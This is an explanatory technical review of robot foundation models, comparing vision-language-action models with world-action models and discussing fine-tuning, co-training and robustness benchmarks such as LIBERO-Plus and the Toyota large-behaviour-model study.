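The unfamiliar test used only five objects: a funnel, a pill bottle, two kinds of lighter and a pair of safety goggles. That may be why the full model scored higher on unfamiliar kinds of object than on familiar ones, since the familiar test included different items and a second scene. Comparing scores within a column is more informative than comparing them across columns. The tests measure only invariance. The researchers did not, for example, jam the drawer to see whether the robot would put the goggles somewhere else.

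### How fine-tuning can erase broad knowledge

Suppose a company fine-tunes such a robot for its own kitchen using 50 demonstrations, all with mugs. The training loss now depends only on how well the model predicts the right movements for mugs, so training does not prevent weight changes that make the model worse at telling a funnel from a lighter. The robot may get better with mugs but lose some of what it learned from web data, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

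A new action expert can add to the damage. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. The backbone's gradients pass through the expert, whose weights are random at first, so early changes to the backbone partly reflect those random weights. Kadam and Parsa write that this can harm the backbone's knowledge of what things are and slow training.

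#### Keeping web data in the mixture

One way to keep a model from forgetting what it learned from web data is co-training, in which it continues to train on web examples alongside robot data. If the model starts to forget what a funnel looks like, its loss on the web examples rises, and training adjusts the weights to correct this. In RT-2, robot data made up about half of the training mixture for the PaLI-X version and about two-thirds for the PaLM-E version.

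Co-training raised the 55-billion-parameter RT-2's average success rate in changed conditions by roughly ten percentage points compared with fine-tuning on robot data alone. The 5-billion-parameter version gained only two points. Its success rate rose from 24% to 60% with the easier unfamiliar objects but fell from 50% to 29% against the harder unfamiliar backgrounds.

Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 vision-language-action models (VLAs) for *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real rollouts. All the models started from a pretrained vision-language model. The baseline was then trained only on 523 hours of actions by the target robots, which eroded the pretrained model's knowledge of images and language. Effective co-training with other data preserved that knowledge.

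Adding web-style image and text data improved performance under changed lighting, textures and camera settings, on new tasks, and with new instructions. So did adding data from other robots. No type of added data significantly changed performance on the original tasks in the original conditions. Tests limited to those tasks and conditions would therefore have missed the benefit, just as RT-1 and RT-2 looked equal before the surroundings changed.

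Image and text data were most useful when they stayed in the training mixture until the end, particularly for unfamiliar objects. Data from other robots worked best in an early stage, before the model specialised in the robot it would control. The training of π0.5 is similar, as its second stage keeps the web data and drops the data from laboratory robots.

When Lin and colleagues combined all the useful data sources, the model succeeded in 72.6% of rollouts on new simulated tasks and completed an average of 69.4% of the real instruction-following tasks. They report improvements over the baseline of 36.4% and 45.3%, respectively.

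Different kinds of data mattered most in the two projects. Lin and colleagues found the largest gains from images paired with text, including written descriptions of robot and human videos, whereas π0.5 depended more on data from other robots. This may be because the projects tested different abilities. Lin and colleagues' new tasks used objects and environments the robot had already encountered, and many tested whether it could interpret a category such as "red food". π0.5 had to move around and handle objects in new rooms, which requires more varied movement.

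#### Protecting the backbone directly

Another remedy is to stop the action expert's gradients from reaching the backbone. The expert still uses the backbone's output, but its errors change only its own weights. The backbone learns about robots separately, by predicting actions written as tokens. Kadam and Parsa call this method knowledge insulation and trace it to a May 2025 version of π0.5.

The contribution of the action tokens themselves is less clear. Lin and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding them as an extra training signal, and one common type worsened performance on new tasks. They suggest that the tokens shift the backbone towards reproducing exact movements and away from more general features. Their comparison varied the tokens but not the path of the gradients, so it does not show whether blocking the gradients works.

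A simpler option is to freeze the backbone so that its weights cannot change. NVIDIA did this for GR00T N1.5, a model for humanoid robots. According to Kadam and Parsa, NVIDIA reports that N1.5 followed instructions in 93.3% of cases on one set of humanoid tasks, compared with 46.6% for the previous version, N1. But N1.5 also had a newer backbone, an additional training objective and new data, so freezing may account for only part of the gain. A completely frozen backbone cannot learn visual details that matter to a robot but rarely appear in captions. In the next version, NVIDIA allowed the top four layers of the backbone to change.

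#### Learning a new task from little data

Broad training can also make fine-tuning more effective. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned their combined model on 200 demonstrations of each of three long tasks, such as packing items into a string bag. It completed 90.2% of the work on average, which they describe as 22.8% better than the model trained only on the target robots' data and 42.9% better than single-task policies trained from scratch. The weaker models often failed at precise steps, such as fitting a cap onto a bottle.

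Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a similar effect with far more physical data. By November 2025 the company had collected 270,000 hours of real manipulation, compared with the 400 hours from π0.5's own type of robot. Models trained on more of this data had higher success rates after fine-tuning on 5.6 hours of recordings for particular tasks. These recordings came from different people and places than the earlier data, so the models had not seen the same scenes before. Models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 7 billion continued to benefit from more training. The company also found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than the amount.

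These experiments measured success on the new tasks. A model could do well on them and still forget other things, such as how to recognise a funnel, so a good result after fine-tuning does not show that the model has kept its broad knowledge.

### World-action models

World-action models (WAMs) are the other main design. They usually start from a model that has learned to generate video, and they predict what the robot will see next as well as what it should do. In Kadam and Parsa's notation, a WAM learns

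p(O_(t+1:t+k), A_t | o_t, ℓ_t)

where O_(t+1:t+k) stands for the next k camera frames, or a compressed description of them, and A_t is the action chunk. A standard VLA learns only the action part.

Robot models use video prediction to produce movement in several ways. UniPi, an early system, generates a video of the task and then uses a second model to infer the actions that connect the frames. Other systems generate the video and the actions together. DreamZero, a world action model (WAM) with 14 billion parameters, replaces its predicted frames with real camera images after every action chunk, so prediction errors do not accumulate. Some models learn to predict video during training but skip this step when the robot is running, which saves time.

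There is reason to expect WAMs to handle new dynamics because they learn from videos, which show things sliding, rolling, tipping and bending. Nobody needs to label these videos with robot actions. A captioned picture of a wet plate doesn't show how the plate moves, so a VLA learns that mainly from robot recordings, which may contain few wet plates. A model that can predict that a pen will roll when pushed has information that RT-2 seemed to lack. If a WAM can predict the results of different actions, it can compare them before the robot moves. Cosmos Policy, for example, estimates the future state and how good that state would be.

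Video models are weaker at language than vision-language-action models (VLAs). They learn how scenes change but get less training in following instructions or reasoning about them. Generating video also takes a lot of computing power, and DreamZero needed extensive optimisation to run at about 7 updates per second. Some newer models therefore combine the two designs. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, for example, is a VLA that uses a small world model to generate pictures of its next subgoal.

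*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of adding future prediction to a vision-language-action (VLA) model, while keeping the backbone and training procedure the same. The models predicted features of future images instead of every pixel. The loss was L = L_action + λ·L_world, where L_world measures the error in the predicted features and λ sets its weight.

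On LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks with seven kinds of change, the original VLA had an average success rate of 71.8%. The four versions with future prediction averaged between 72.9% and 76.2%. The best one raised success under changed camera views from 48.2% to 59.7%, but it improved less when the robot started in an unusual pose, from 51.4% to 53.5%. The other three versions did slightly worse than the original from those poses.

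One version used future prediction only in training, and that part of the network was removed before the robot acted. It still averaged 74.1%, so about half of the largest gain did not require prediction while the robot was working. Learning to predict seems to have improved how the backbone represents a scene.

LIBERO-Plus changes how things look and where they are, but not friction or weight, so these figures provide little evidence about how the models handle unfamiliar physical conditions. Ma and colleagues also report notable gains on tasks with moving objects, which is closer to the original argument. But a wet plate and a dry one can look the same in a camera image, so a WAM may still have to infer the difference from a slip.

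## Controlled comparisons of broad and narrow training

RT-1 and RT-2 had both learned many tasks, so comparing them could not show whether training on other tasks makes a robot more robust at the one it has to do. Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They trained some networks on a single task and others of the same design on hundreds of tasks, then fine-tuned the second group on that single task.

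### One network, two kinds of training

The team trained its broad policies, which it calls large behaviour models, on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. Toyota recorded 545 of those hours, covering 532 tasks, and the rest came from public datasets.

The network produces actions by diffusion, a relative of flow matching. It predicts 16 actions, carries out eight and then predicts again. Its image and text encoders come from CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures. The single-task policies use the same encoders, so "from scratch" means that they had some pretraining but no robot data from other tasks. They were trained for 100,000 steps on each real task, while the broad model was fine-tuned for 30,000.

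Each policy attempted every real task 50 times in each condition, and every simulated task 200 times. For the real trials, an operator arranged the objects by matching the live camera view to a stored image. The policies then each started from that arrangement, in random order, without the operator knowing which one was running. Other staff rechecked about a quarter of the scoring and disagreed about success in 2.3% of cases.

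Even these numbers leave a lot of uncertainty about single tasks. If two policies both succeed about half the time, the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points after 50 rollouts each, and 10 points after 200. Two policies that tie on a real task may therefore still differ considerably.

### How the conditions changed

In simulation, the changed condition combined new lighting, surroundings, camera positions and lens settings. Some scenes also had new colours and textures, and one group had extra objects on the table.

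On the real robots, the team tested two changes separately. In one test, they replaced the main objects with at least five unfamiliar versions and added clutter. In the other, they moved the task to a different robot station, which had its own camera and arm positions and did not appear in the fine-tuning data for that task.

The team deliberately kept the changes moderate. After informal trials, it avoided any change that caused a large share of attempts to fail, because such tests would be little help in judging which policy was better. Nearly all the changes also call for invariance, meaning that the robot should keep acting as it did before. A mug with a new shape may need a different grip, but the tests did not include faults such as a weakened gripper or a jammed drawer.

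### Tasks the broad model had already met

The team first tested the policies on 16 simulated and three real tasks that were part of pretraining. The table shows the number of comparisons in which the fine-tuned broad model was better or worse than the single-task policy by a statistically significant margin. The last row has five comparisons because two of the real tasks were tested under both kinds of change.

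| Condition | Broad model better | No clear difference | Broad model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Simulation, changed | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Real robot, normal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Real robot, changed | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Averaged over tasks, the fine-tuned broad model was ahead in every condition. In simulation, its lead widened after the changes, which is the study's best evidence that broad training adds robustness as well as skill. The real trials do not show this widening, but they included too few tasks to rule it out. In those trials, the broad model was clearly better in two of three comparisons before the changes and two of five after them.

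Without fine-tuning, the broad model did no better than the single-task policies overall. The two were about level in simulation and with unfamiliar real objects. On real robots in normal conditions and at a different station, the broad model did worse. These are the success rates for two of the real tasks in normal conditions:

| Task | Demonstrations | Single-task | Broad, not fine-tuned | Broad, fine-tuned |
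|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a kiwi in the centre of the table | 49 | 44% | 20% | 82% |
| Turn a mug the right way up | 490 | 84% | 56% | 88% |

Fine-tuning helped far more with the kiwi, perhaps because 49 demonstrations alone are too few to learn the task. The untuned model often moved the wrong object. The researchers suspect that its small language encoder interpreted the instruction poorly, and they report early signs that larger VLAs do better. A single-task policy cannot make this mistake because it is trained on only one task.

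#### Two exceptions and a data error

The fine-tuned model did clearly worse than the single-task policy on one simulated task in each condition. In normal conditions, that task was turning a cup upside down, and the fine-tuned model succeeded in 33.5% of rollouts, compared with 68.5% for the single-task policy. In 89 of its 200 rollouts, the fine-tuned model never left its starting position.

The likely cause was that many simulated demonstrations began with idle footage, recorded before the operator moved. The team had removed this footage from the single-task and fine-tuning data, but not from the pretraining data. When they removed it there too, the robot started promptly, but the pretrained model chose the wrong task more often. Oddly, the cup problem disappeared under the changed conditions. The other exception, stacking plates under changed conditions, had no obvious explanation.

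After the trials, the team also found a mistake in the pretraining. Software rescales each robot's positions and gripper widths to a common range before training, but it had used the wrong dataset's settings for some examples. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the researchers corrected the pretrained model and tested it on the 16 simulated tasks. The correction made little difference in normal conditions. Under changed conditions, the corrected model did better overall and on four of the individual tasks. The main results may therefore understate how robust the pretrained model could have been.

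### New tasks and fewer demonstrations

The researchers also fine-tuned the broad model on tasks missing from its pretraining. Three of these were simple simulated tasks, and the model clearly outperformed the single-task policy on two of them under normal conditions and on all three after the changes.

Ten other tasks were long and difficult, five on real robots and five in simulation. In one, the robot cores an apple, cuts it in half, slices it, wipes the knife and puts it back in its sheath, which can take three minutes. Complete successes were rare, so the team also measured the share of steps each policy finished. On that measure, the broad model was clearly better on four of the five real tasks and on four of the five simulated ones, both before and after the changes. When only complete successes were counted, it was clearly better on three of the simulated tasks in normal conditions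 but only one after the changes, when few attempts succeeded.

The broad model also needed fewer demonstrations. In simulation, it matched the single-task policies with less than 30% of the task's data. On the real task of setting a breakfast tray, the single-task policy trained on all 229 demonstrations never succeeded. The broad model did better after fine-tuning on 15% of them, or about 34.

More pretraining data steadily improved the results on the difficult simulated tasks. The team ran this test only in normal conditions, so it does not show whether robustness grows at the same rate.

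### What the comparison isolates

The single-task and fine-tuned policies share a network design and demonstrations of the test task, so the difference in their performance comes mostly from the fine-tuned policies' earlier robot training. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two companies' models, which may differ in size, cameras and software as well as data.

Some test conditions, though, were new only to the single-task policy. Pretraining included recordings from all nine of Toyota's real stations, so the broad model had already seen the "different" stations during other tasks. Pretraining also included real demonstrations of most of the simulated tasks, so some of the broad model's advantage on familiar tasks may come from extra examples of the same task. This second problem does not affect the results on new tasks.

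All the policies trained on randomly cropped and recoloured images, but the team did not test a single-task policy trained in widely varied conditions. Such training might have closed much of the gap.

The researchers tested only one network design, and their statistics do not account for chance variation between training runs. Their case for broad training also depends on fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence later reported that π0.7 could match specialist policies, so fine-tuning may become less necessary as the models improve.

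### World-action models against VLAs

Researchers also disagree about whether VLAs or world-action models (WAMs) cope better with change. Two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers.

#### Public models under the same changes

*Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models on two sets of simulated tasks. LIBERO-Plus uses one robot arm, and RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which the researchers built from 50 tasks, uses two. Both apply seven kinds of change, mostly to what the robot sees. The table shows some of the success rates, with the drop in percentage points.

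| Tasks | Model | Type | Original | Changed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms | LingBot-VA | WAM | 92.1% | 74.2% | 17.9 |
| Two arms | MOTUS | Mixed | 87.0% | 71.5% | 15.5 |
| Two arms | π0.5 | VLA | 78.4% | 58.6% | 19.8 |
| Two arms | X-VLA | VLA | 65.6% | 53.1% | 12.5 |
| One arm | π0.5 | VLA | 96.9% | 85.7% | 11.2 |
| One arm | Cosmos-Policy | WAM | 98.5% | 82.2% | 16.3 |
| One arm | GE-Act | WAM | 94.4% | 80.3% | 14.1 |
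| One arm | X-VLA | VLA | 98.1% | 71.4% | 26.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that WAMs are strongly robust, and that VLAs can match them on some tasks but usually need more varied robot data to do so. The two-arm results partly support this. LingBot-VA led π0.5 by 13.7 points before the changes and 15.6 points after them, so most of its final lead came from being better at the original tasks. On the one-arm tasks, π0.5 scored higher than both WAMs after the changes and lost fewer points than either.

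Average success rates also conceal wide variation between kinds of change. LingBot-VA succeeded in more than 80% of rollouts with altered lighting, image noise or added clutter, but in only 28.9% when the camera moved and 36.2% when the arms started in a different pose. The researchers suggest that what a model learns from video helps little when the geometry of the scene changes. MOTUS, which combines a video model with a vision-language model, succeeded in 85.0% of rollouts from unusual starting poses but only 21.6% with a moved camera.

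#### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, finds that WAMs do better in conditions like those in training, while VLAs generalise better to unfamiliar ones. It calls the comparison between StarVLA, a VLA, and Fast-WAM its cleanest. Neither model had any robot training before learning the test tasks.

| Training and test conditions | StarVLA | Fast-WAM |
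|---|---|---|
| One arm, original tasks | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| One arm, seven kinds of change (LIBERO-Plus) | 74.1% | 51.5% |
| Two arms, trained and tested in tidy scenes | 46.5% | 77.8% |
| Two arms, trained in tidy scenes, tested in randomised ones | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Two arms, trained and tested in both (average) | 88.3% | 91.9% |

Both models failed nearly every time in the fourth row, so it provides almost no evidence about which is more robust. The case for the VLA in this pair therefore depends on LIBERO-Plus, where Fast-WAM was especially weak with a moved camera (16.4%) and image noise (37.7%).

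A different choice of WAM would have reversed that result. ImageWAM also had no earlier robot training but scored 83.1% on LIBERO-Plus, nine points above StarVLA. It predicts a single future image instead of a stretch of video. Wang and colleagues suggest that predicting many frames lets errors build up, and that detailed pixel predictions are sensitive to noise and camera position. Being-H0.7, a WAM that predicts more abstract features, scored 82.1%. Ma and colleagues similarly found that predicting features that capture what things are, not just how they look, gave the best results in unfamiliar conditions. The weakness may therefore come from one way of predicting the future rather than from WAMs in general.

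#### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in how far their "changed" test conditions depart from the training conditions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 27,500 two-arm demonstrations, 25,000 of which came from heavily randomised scenes, so their two-arm tests were less unfamiliar than they appear. Fast-WAM succeeded in 91.8% of rollouts in randomised scenes after training on such scenes, but in only 1.9% after training on 2,500 demonstrations from tidy scenes alone. The smaller training set had fewer demonstrations as well as less variety, but Fast-WAM trained on it still succeeded in 77.8% of rollouts in tidy scenes.

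Read this way, the studies largely agree. The WAM led on the two-arm tasks, where training had covered many of the variations, while the strongest VLA led on the one-arm tasks, where training had not.

The effect of the amount of earlier robot data is harder to separate from the effect of model type. Wang and colleagues trained their own WAM, OpenWAM-α, on about 6,400 hours of recordings of people and robots. It learned the two-arm tasks only in tidy scenes, and its success rate fell from 89.4% in tidy scenes to 48.7% in randomised scenes. Qwen-RobotManip, a VLA, fell from 84.7% to 69.4%, but it had more pretraining data. π0.5 fell less than OpenWAM-α, from 70.7% to 46.0%, but still finished slightly behind it.

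In a more controlled test, the same researchers compared one WAM design with no embodied pretraining and with 600 hours of it. As in the Toyota study, the extra data helped modestly in familiar conditions and much more in unfamiliar ones. Robot recordings alone gave the best results in familiar conditions, while a mixture of robot recordings and first-person videos of people worked best in unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that enough varied data can make up for the weaknesses of either type of model, whereas Zhang and colleagues claim this only for VLAs.

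Differences in software can change a model's score by as much as the gaps between the models being compared. The VLA π0 scored 53.6% on LIBERO-Plus in earlier published results and 69.4% when Zhang and colleagues ran it with another version of the code. That difference of almost 16 points is about the same as LingBot-VA's lead over π0.5.

#### Trials on real robots

WAMs have done better in real-world trials. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, DreamZero's developers report that it generalised more than twice as well as leading VLAs to new tasks and environments. They argue that VLAs cope well with new words and objects but struggle with movements they were not trained on. Most of LIBERO-Plus does not test new movements, because the robot performs its usual tasks in scenes that look different. Zhang and colleagues left DreamZero out of their tests, mainly because retraining it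 would have cost too much.

Wang and colleagues compared OpenWAM-α with π0.5 on a robot with human-like hands, which had not appeared in OpenWAM-α's pretraining. One task was to put shuttlecocks into a tube. In familiar conditions, OpenWAM-α put away 29 of 35 (83%) and π0.5 put away 11 of 35 (31%). When the objects, layout, lighting or background changed, OpenWAM-α put away 30 of 57 (53%) and π0.5 put away 17 of 54 (31%). OpenWAM-α's success rate fell while π0.5's did not, but OpenWAM-α remained ahead. In the changed conditions, OpenWAM-α put away every shuttlecock in four of 15 attempts and π0.5 did so in three of 15, a difference too small to mean much.

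WAMs are also slower. Zhang and colleagues found that the WAMs took at least 4.8 times as long as π0.5 to produce each chunk of actions. In the two-arm simulations, LingBot-VA needed 5.2 seconds per chunk, compared with 0.06 seconds for π0.5. A faster setting for real robots cut LingBot-VA's time to about half a second, which is still slow for reacting to a sudden change such as a plate starting to slide.

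#### What predicting the future adds

Some researchers keep the network's design fixed and change only what it learns to predict. In *VLAFlow*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one design with four objectives on about 5,000 hours of mixed robot data. Training on actions alone was sensitive to the mixture of data. Adding language helped preserve the model's general knowledge of images and words, while predicting features of the future improved how it represented the effects of actions. These benefits differ enough that a model might use both objectives.

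*Beyond Task Success* (2026) looked at how robots behave during a task as well as whether they finish it. It reports that WAMs often made more progress with the target object and disturbed other objects less than VLAs did. The study compared existing public models in simulation, so it cannot show whether future prediction caused the difference.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested prediction more directly by adding a world model to an existing VLA. The VLA proposed eight actions, and the world model chose among them by predicting their results. This raised success on 16 familiar tasks from 65% to 77%, and on new variants of familiar objects from 25% to 49%. An untrained predictor did worse than the VLA alone, so the gain came from what the world model had learned. On new types of object or movement, success stayed near zero with or without the world model, because none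 of the VLA's proposals were good.

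## Stress tests of robot foundation models

A perturbation benchmark measures how far a model's success rate falls when one thing is changed in tasks it already does well. *LIBERO-Plus*, by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), introduced the benchmark used in several of the 2026 comparisons between VLAs and world-action models. They generated 14,000 altered versions of 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, such as putting a tin of soup in a basket, then removed those that all or most of their test models could solve, leaving 10,030.

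The alterations are of seven kinds:

- The main camera moves up to twice as far away, swings round the scene or turns by up to 10 degrees.
- The arm starts with its joints at different angles.
- A language model rewrites the instruction, for example by calling a plate a flat surface for holding food.
- The lights change colour or direction, or stop casting shadows.
- The walls, floor or table get new textures.
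- Blur, fog or glass-like distortion degrades the images.
- Extra objects appear, or the target object moves.

Most of these changes should not affect how the robot moves. The main exceptions are a new starting pose and a displaced target, which require a different movement. No test requires the robot to notice that an action has failed and try something else.

### How ten models did

Five of the ten models are OpenVLA, three fine-tuned variants of it, and a model that adds reinforcement learning to one of those variants. The table gives success rates for two of the variants, both called OpenVLA-OFT, and for two models from Physical Intelligence, π0 and π0-FAST. Unlike π0, π0-FAST produces its actions as compressed tokens.

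| Condition | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 94.2% | 85.5% | 97.1% | 95.3% |
| Moved camera | 15.8% | 66.4% | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| New starting pose | 6.6% | 24.8% | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Reworded instruction | 61.0% | 63.3% | 81.5% | 73.2% |
| New lighting | 79.6% | 73.0% | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| New background | 78.5% | 67.7% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
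| Image noise | 79.4% | 75.8% | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Changed layout | 70.4% | 70.3% | 77.1% | 72.3% |

Across all ten models, the average drop was 62 percentage points with a moved camera and 60 with a new starting pose, compared with 25 for reworded instructions and 23 for new backgrounds. An unfamiliar starting pose acts like an early error, and π0 rarely recovered from it.

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, which fits a two-degree turn of the camera but not a doubling of its distance. They credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and π0-FAST, but π0-FAST succeeded four times as often as π0 with a moved camera, so the data cannot be the whole explanation.

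### Memorised positions and ignored instructions

The researchers ran several follow-up tests to find out which information the models were using. In one, success fell almost to zero when they replaced the images from every camera with black frames. When they blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of rollouts, using just the camera on the robot's wrist.

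The wrist camera sits close to the objects, so new lighting changes its view less. It also stays in place when the main camera moves, which probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT did much better with it than without. OpenVLA, Nora and WorldVLA, which have no wrist camera, lost between 50 and 72 points under new lighting. But OpenVLA-OFT lost only 27 points under new lighting when run without its wrist camera, so the other three models must have had other weaknesses too.

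The researchers then tested the two kinds of layout change separately. Adding objects to the table made little difference to five of the models, including π0, but moving the target caused large drops in performance. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where the target usually stands. This is plausible, but a model could also locate the target correctly and fail to pick it up because the demonstrations didn't include the movement needed to reach the new place.

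The researchers also tested how OpenVLA-OFT responds to changed instructions. When they left the instruction blank, its success rate hardly changed on a group of tasks that involve picking out an object, and fell substantially only on long tasks. They then named a different object from the same scene, changing "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", for example. Success dropped almost to zero, and in nearly all the recordings they examined, the robot carried out the original task, in one case fetching the soup when told to fetch the butter.

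These results show that a small drop after rewording need not mean that a model understands the new wording. They do not support the paper's occasional suggestion that the models ignore language altogether. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of the object tasks but only 53.2% of the tasks in a group where the same scene comes with many different goals. There, the scene does not reveal the goal, so the model had to use the instruction, and it often failed when the instruction was reworded.

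### Newer models on the same tests

By late 2026 the best scores were much higher. NEO-VLA, a model with 2 billion parameters, succeeded in 94.5% of the moved-camera tasks. Most VLAs pass images through a separate pretrained vision network first. NEO-VLA feeds small image patches straight into its backbone, and its action expert can read the backbone's early layers, where fine spatial detail is still available. Fan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Actions*, compare it with other models on the full set of 10,030 tasks:

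| Change | π0 | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip, from scratch | Qwen-RobotManip | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved camera | 13.8% | 78.4% | 70.4% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| New starting pose | 6.0% | 73.6% | 44.9% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Reworded instruction | 58.8% | 80.8% | 88.1% | 85.6% | 91.7% |
| New lighting | 85.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.6% | 96.2% |
| New background | 81.4% | 94.1% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 96.6% |
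| Image noise | 79.0% | 89.0% | 84.4% | 97.7% | 96.9% |
| Changed layout | 68.9% | 84.5% | 79.1% | 87.3% | 82.4% |
| All tasks | 53.6% | 84.4% | 78.3% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

NEO-VLA's lead comes mostly from cameras and wording. With a new starting pose or a changed layout, it did slightly worse than π0.5.

It is unclear how much of the camera result comes from NEO-VLA's design. Fan and colleagues pretrained the model on about 9,900 hours of public robot recordings with more than 7,000 camera views. The model also receives each camera's orientation and lens properties as input, which could help when a camera moves. Fan and colleagues do not report whether the demonstrations used to prepare the model for this test included moved cameras. They also warn that training data and camera set-ups differ between papers, so the table is not a controlled comparison.

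LIBERO-Pro, another altered version of the same tasks, gives a much less flattering picture. These are some of the scores that Fan and colleagues report:

| Model | Objects look different | Objects moved | Instruction reworded | Goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 20.8% | 95.8% | 0.8% |
| NEO-VLA | 84.3% | 3.0% | 98.0% | 6.3% |

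NEO-VLA scored 82.4% on changed layouts in LIBERO-Plus but 3.0% on moved objects in LIBERO-Pro. Part of the reason may be that the LIBERO-Plus figure averages results from tests with displaced targets and tests with extra objects, which are easier to ignore. The two benchmarks may also move objects by different amounts. Either way, a high overall score on LIBERO-Plus does not mean that a model can pick things up from new places or follow new instructions in a familiar scene.

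Fan and colleagues also tested NEO-VLA on a real robot, after fine-tuning it on 50 demonstrations of each of three tabletop tasks. NEO-VLA succeeded in 42 of 60 attempts and π0.5 in 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half the attempts took place in unfamiliar conditions, but the published totals combine both halves, so they do not show how much either model's performance dropped in those conditions.

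### Is the weakness in the model or in its fine-tuning?

Developers fine-tune each model on LIBERO's few dozen tasks before these tests. A critic can therefore argue that the results reflect this narrow last stage of training more than the underlying foundation model. Fine-tuning may have taught a model to complete the tasks without using abilities it already had, such as telling butter from soup.

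Fan and colleagues provide strong evidence that the last stage of training matters. They continued NEO-VLA's training in two ways: one version kept training on images and text as well as actions, while the other trained only on actions. Both versions learned two-arm tasks in tidy scenes and were then tested in randomised ones. The first succeeded in 69.4% of rollouts. The actions-only version succeeded in 10.7% and could no longer produce valid text, an extreme case of losing pretrained knowledge.

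Pretraining still makes a difference after fine-tuning. The pretrained version of Qwen-RobotManip scored 89.0% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 78.3% for the version labelled "scratch". With a new starting pose, the difference was 31 points. These gaps suggest that the test measures more than the effects of fine-tuning.

*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, all trained on LIBERO, in 270 new scenarios. Some resembled LIBERO's tasks, while others introduced unfamiliar objects, layouts or combinations of steps. On average, the models succeeded in 32.9% of rollouts in the familiar scenarios and 7.2% in the unfamiliar ones. π0.5 succeeded in 64.1% and 45.5%, respectively. SimpleVLA-RL, which had a reported success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO, averaged 8.0% overall. Since all 12 models had learned the same LIBERO tasks, π0.5's advantage probably comes from its broader pretraining,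 its design or both.

These tests measure a foundation model together with its fine-tuning, so their results do not show the limit of what the pretrained model could do. But a company that adapts a model to its own kitchen with a small set of demonstrations is doing much the same thing as these researchers, and can expect similar weaknesses.

### A pretrained model and a small one on the same demonstrations

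*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares a broadly trained model, π0.5, with a much smaller policy called ACT. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 and trained ACT from scratch, apart from a pretrained text encoder. Both learned from the same 100 demonstrations of each simulated task. The researchers used 16 one-arm tasks and 12 two-arm tasks, and ran 200 rollouts of every task under every change.

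| Measure | ACT, one arm | π0.5, one arm | ACT, two arms | π0.5, two arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success with no change | 29.2% | 21.2% | 44.5% | 12.6% |
| Average loss, visual changes | 28.6 | 7.7 | 29.1 | 9.9 |
| Average loss, reworded instruction | 0.3 | 19.2 | 0.6 | 24.0 |
| Average loss, randomised object positions | 21.8 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 51.4 |

The paper does not always make clear whether a loss is in percentage points or relative to the original success rate, so it is safest to compare figures within a row. When the scene looked different, π0.5's success rate fell about a third as much as ACT's. Broad visual training should have this effect, but the difference may also come from π0.5's vision network, which has about 36 times as many parameters as ACT's.

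π0.5 was still the less useful policy on the two-arm tasks. Even if ACT's losses on those tasks are in percentage points, ACT succeeded at least 15% of the time under the average visual change, more often than π0.5 did with no change. Morgan and colleagues suggest that π0.5 is a better generalist than ACT but a worse specialist.

Unequal training is another possible reason. On the one-arm tasks, ACT processed 256 examples at a time for 130,000 steps, or about 33 million examples including repeats. π0.5 processed four at a time for 500,000 steps, or 2 million examples. More fine-tuning might have raised π0.5's success rate, but perhaps also made it somewhat less robust.

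ACT scored almost perfectly with reworded instructions, but it did almost as well when the researchers replaced the instruction with random English words. This suggests that it ignored the text and worked out the task from the scene. π0.5 did use the instruction, but it was sensitive to the wording. On the two-arm tasks, paraphrasing the instruction reduced its success rate by 63.6% relative to the original wording. An instruction from a different task reduced it by 87.8%, but a large drop is expected there because a robot that follows the new instruction no longer does the old task.

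To check the simulation, the researchers trained ACT on five of the one-arm tasks with a real robot. Simulated success rates explained only about half of the variation in real ones. The simulation better predicted what share of its original success rate the robot kept after each change, with an average error of 12.3 percentage points. The researchers did not run this check with π0.5.

### Small shifts and several changes at once

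Average success rates can hide how easily a policy's behaviour changes. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran each simulated household task twice with the same starting state and random seed, once normally and once with a single change. They tested GR00T N1.5 on four long tasks, such as washing lettuce, with 20 starting states each. Without changes, it succeeded in 73.8% of rollouts.

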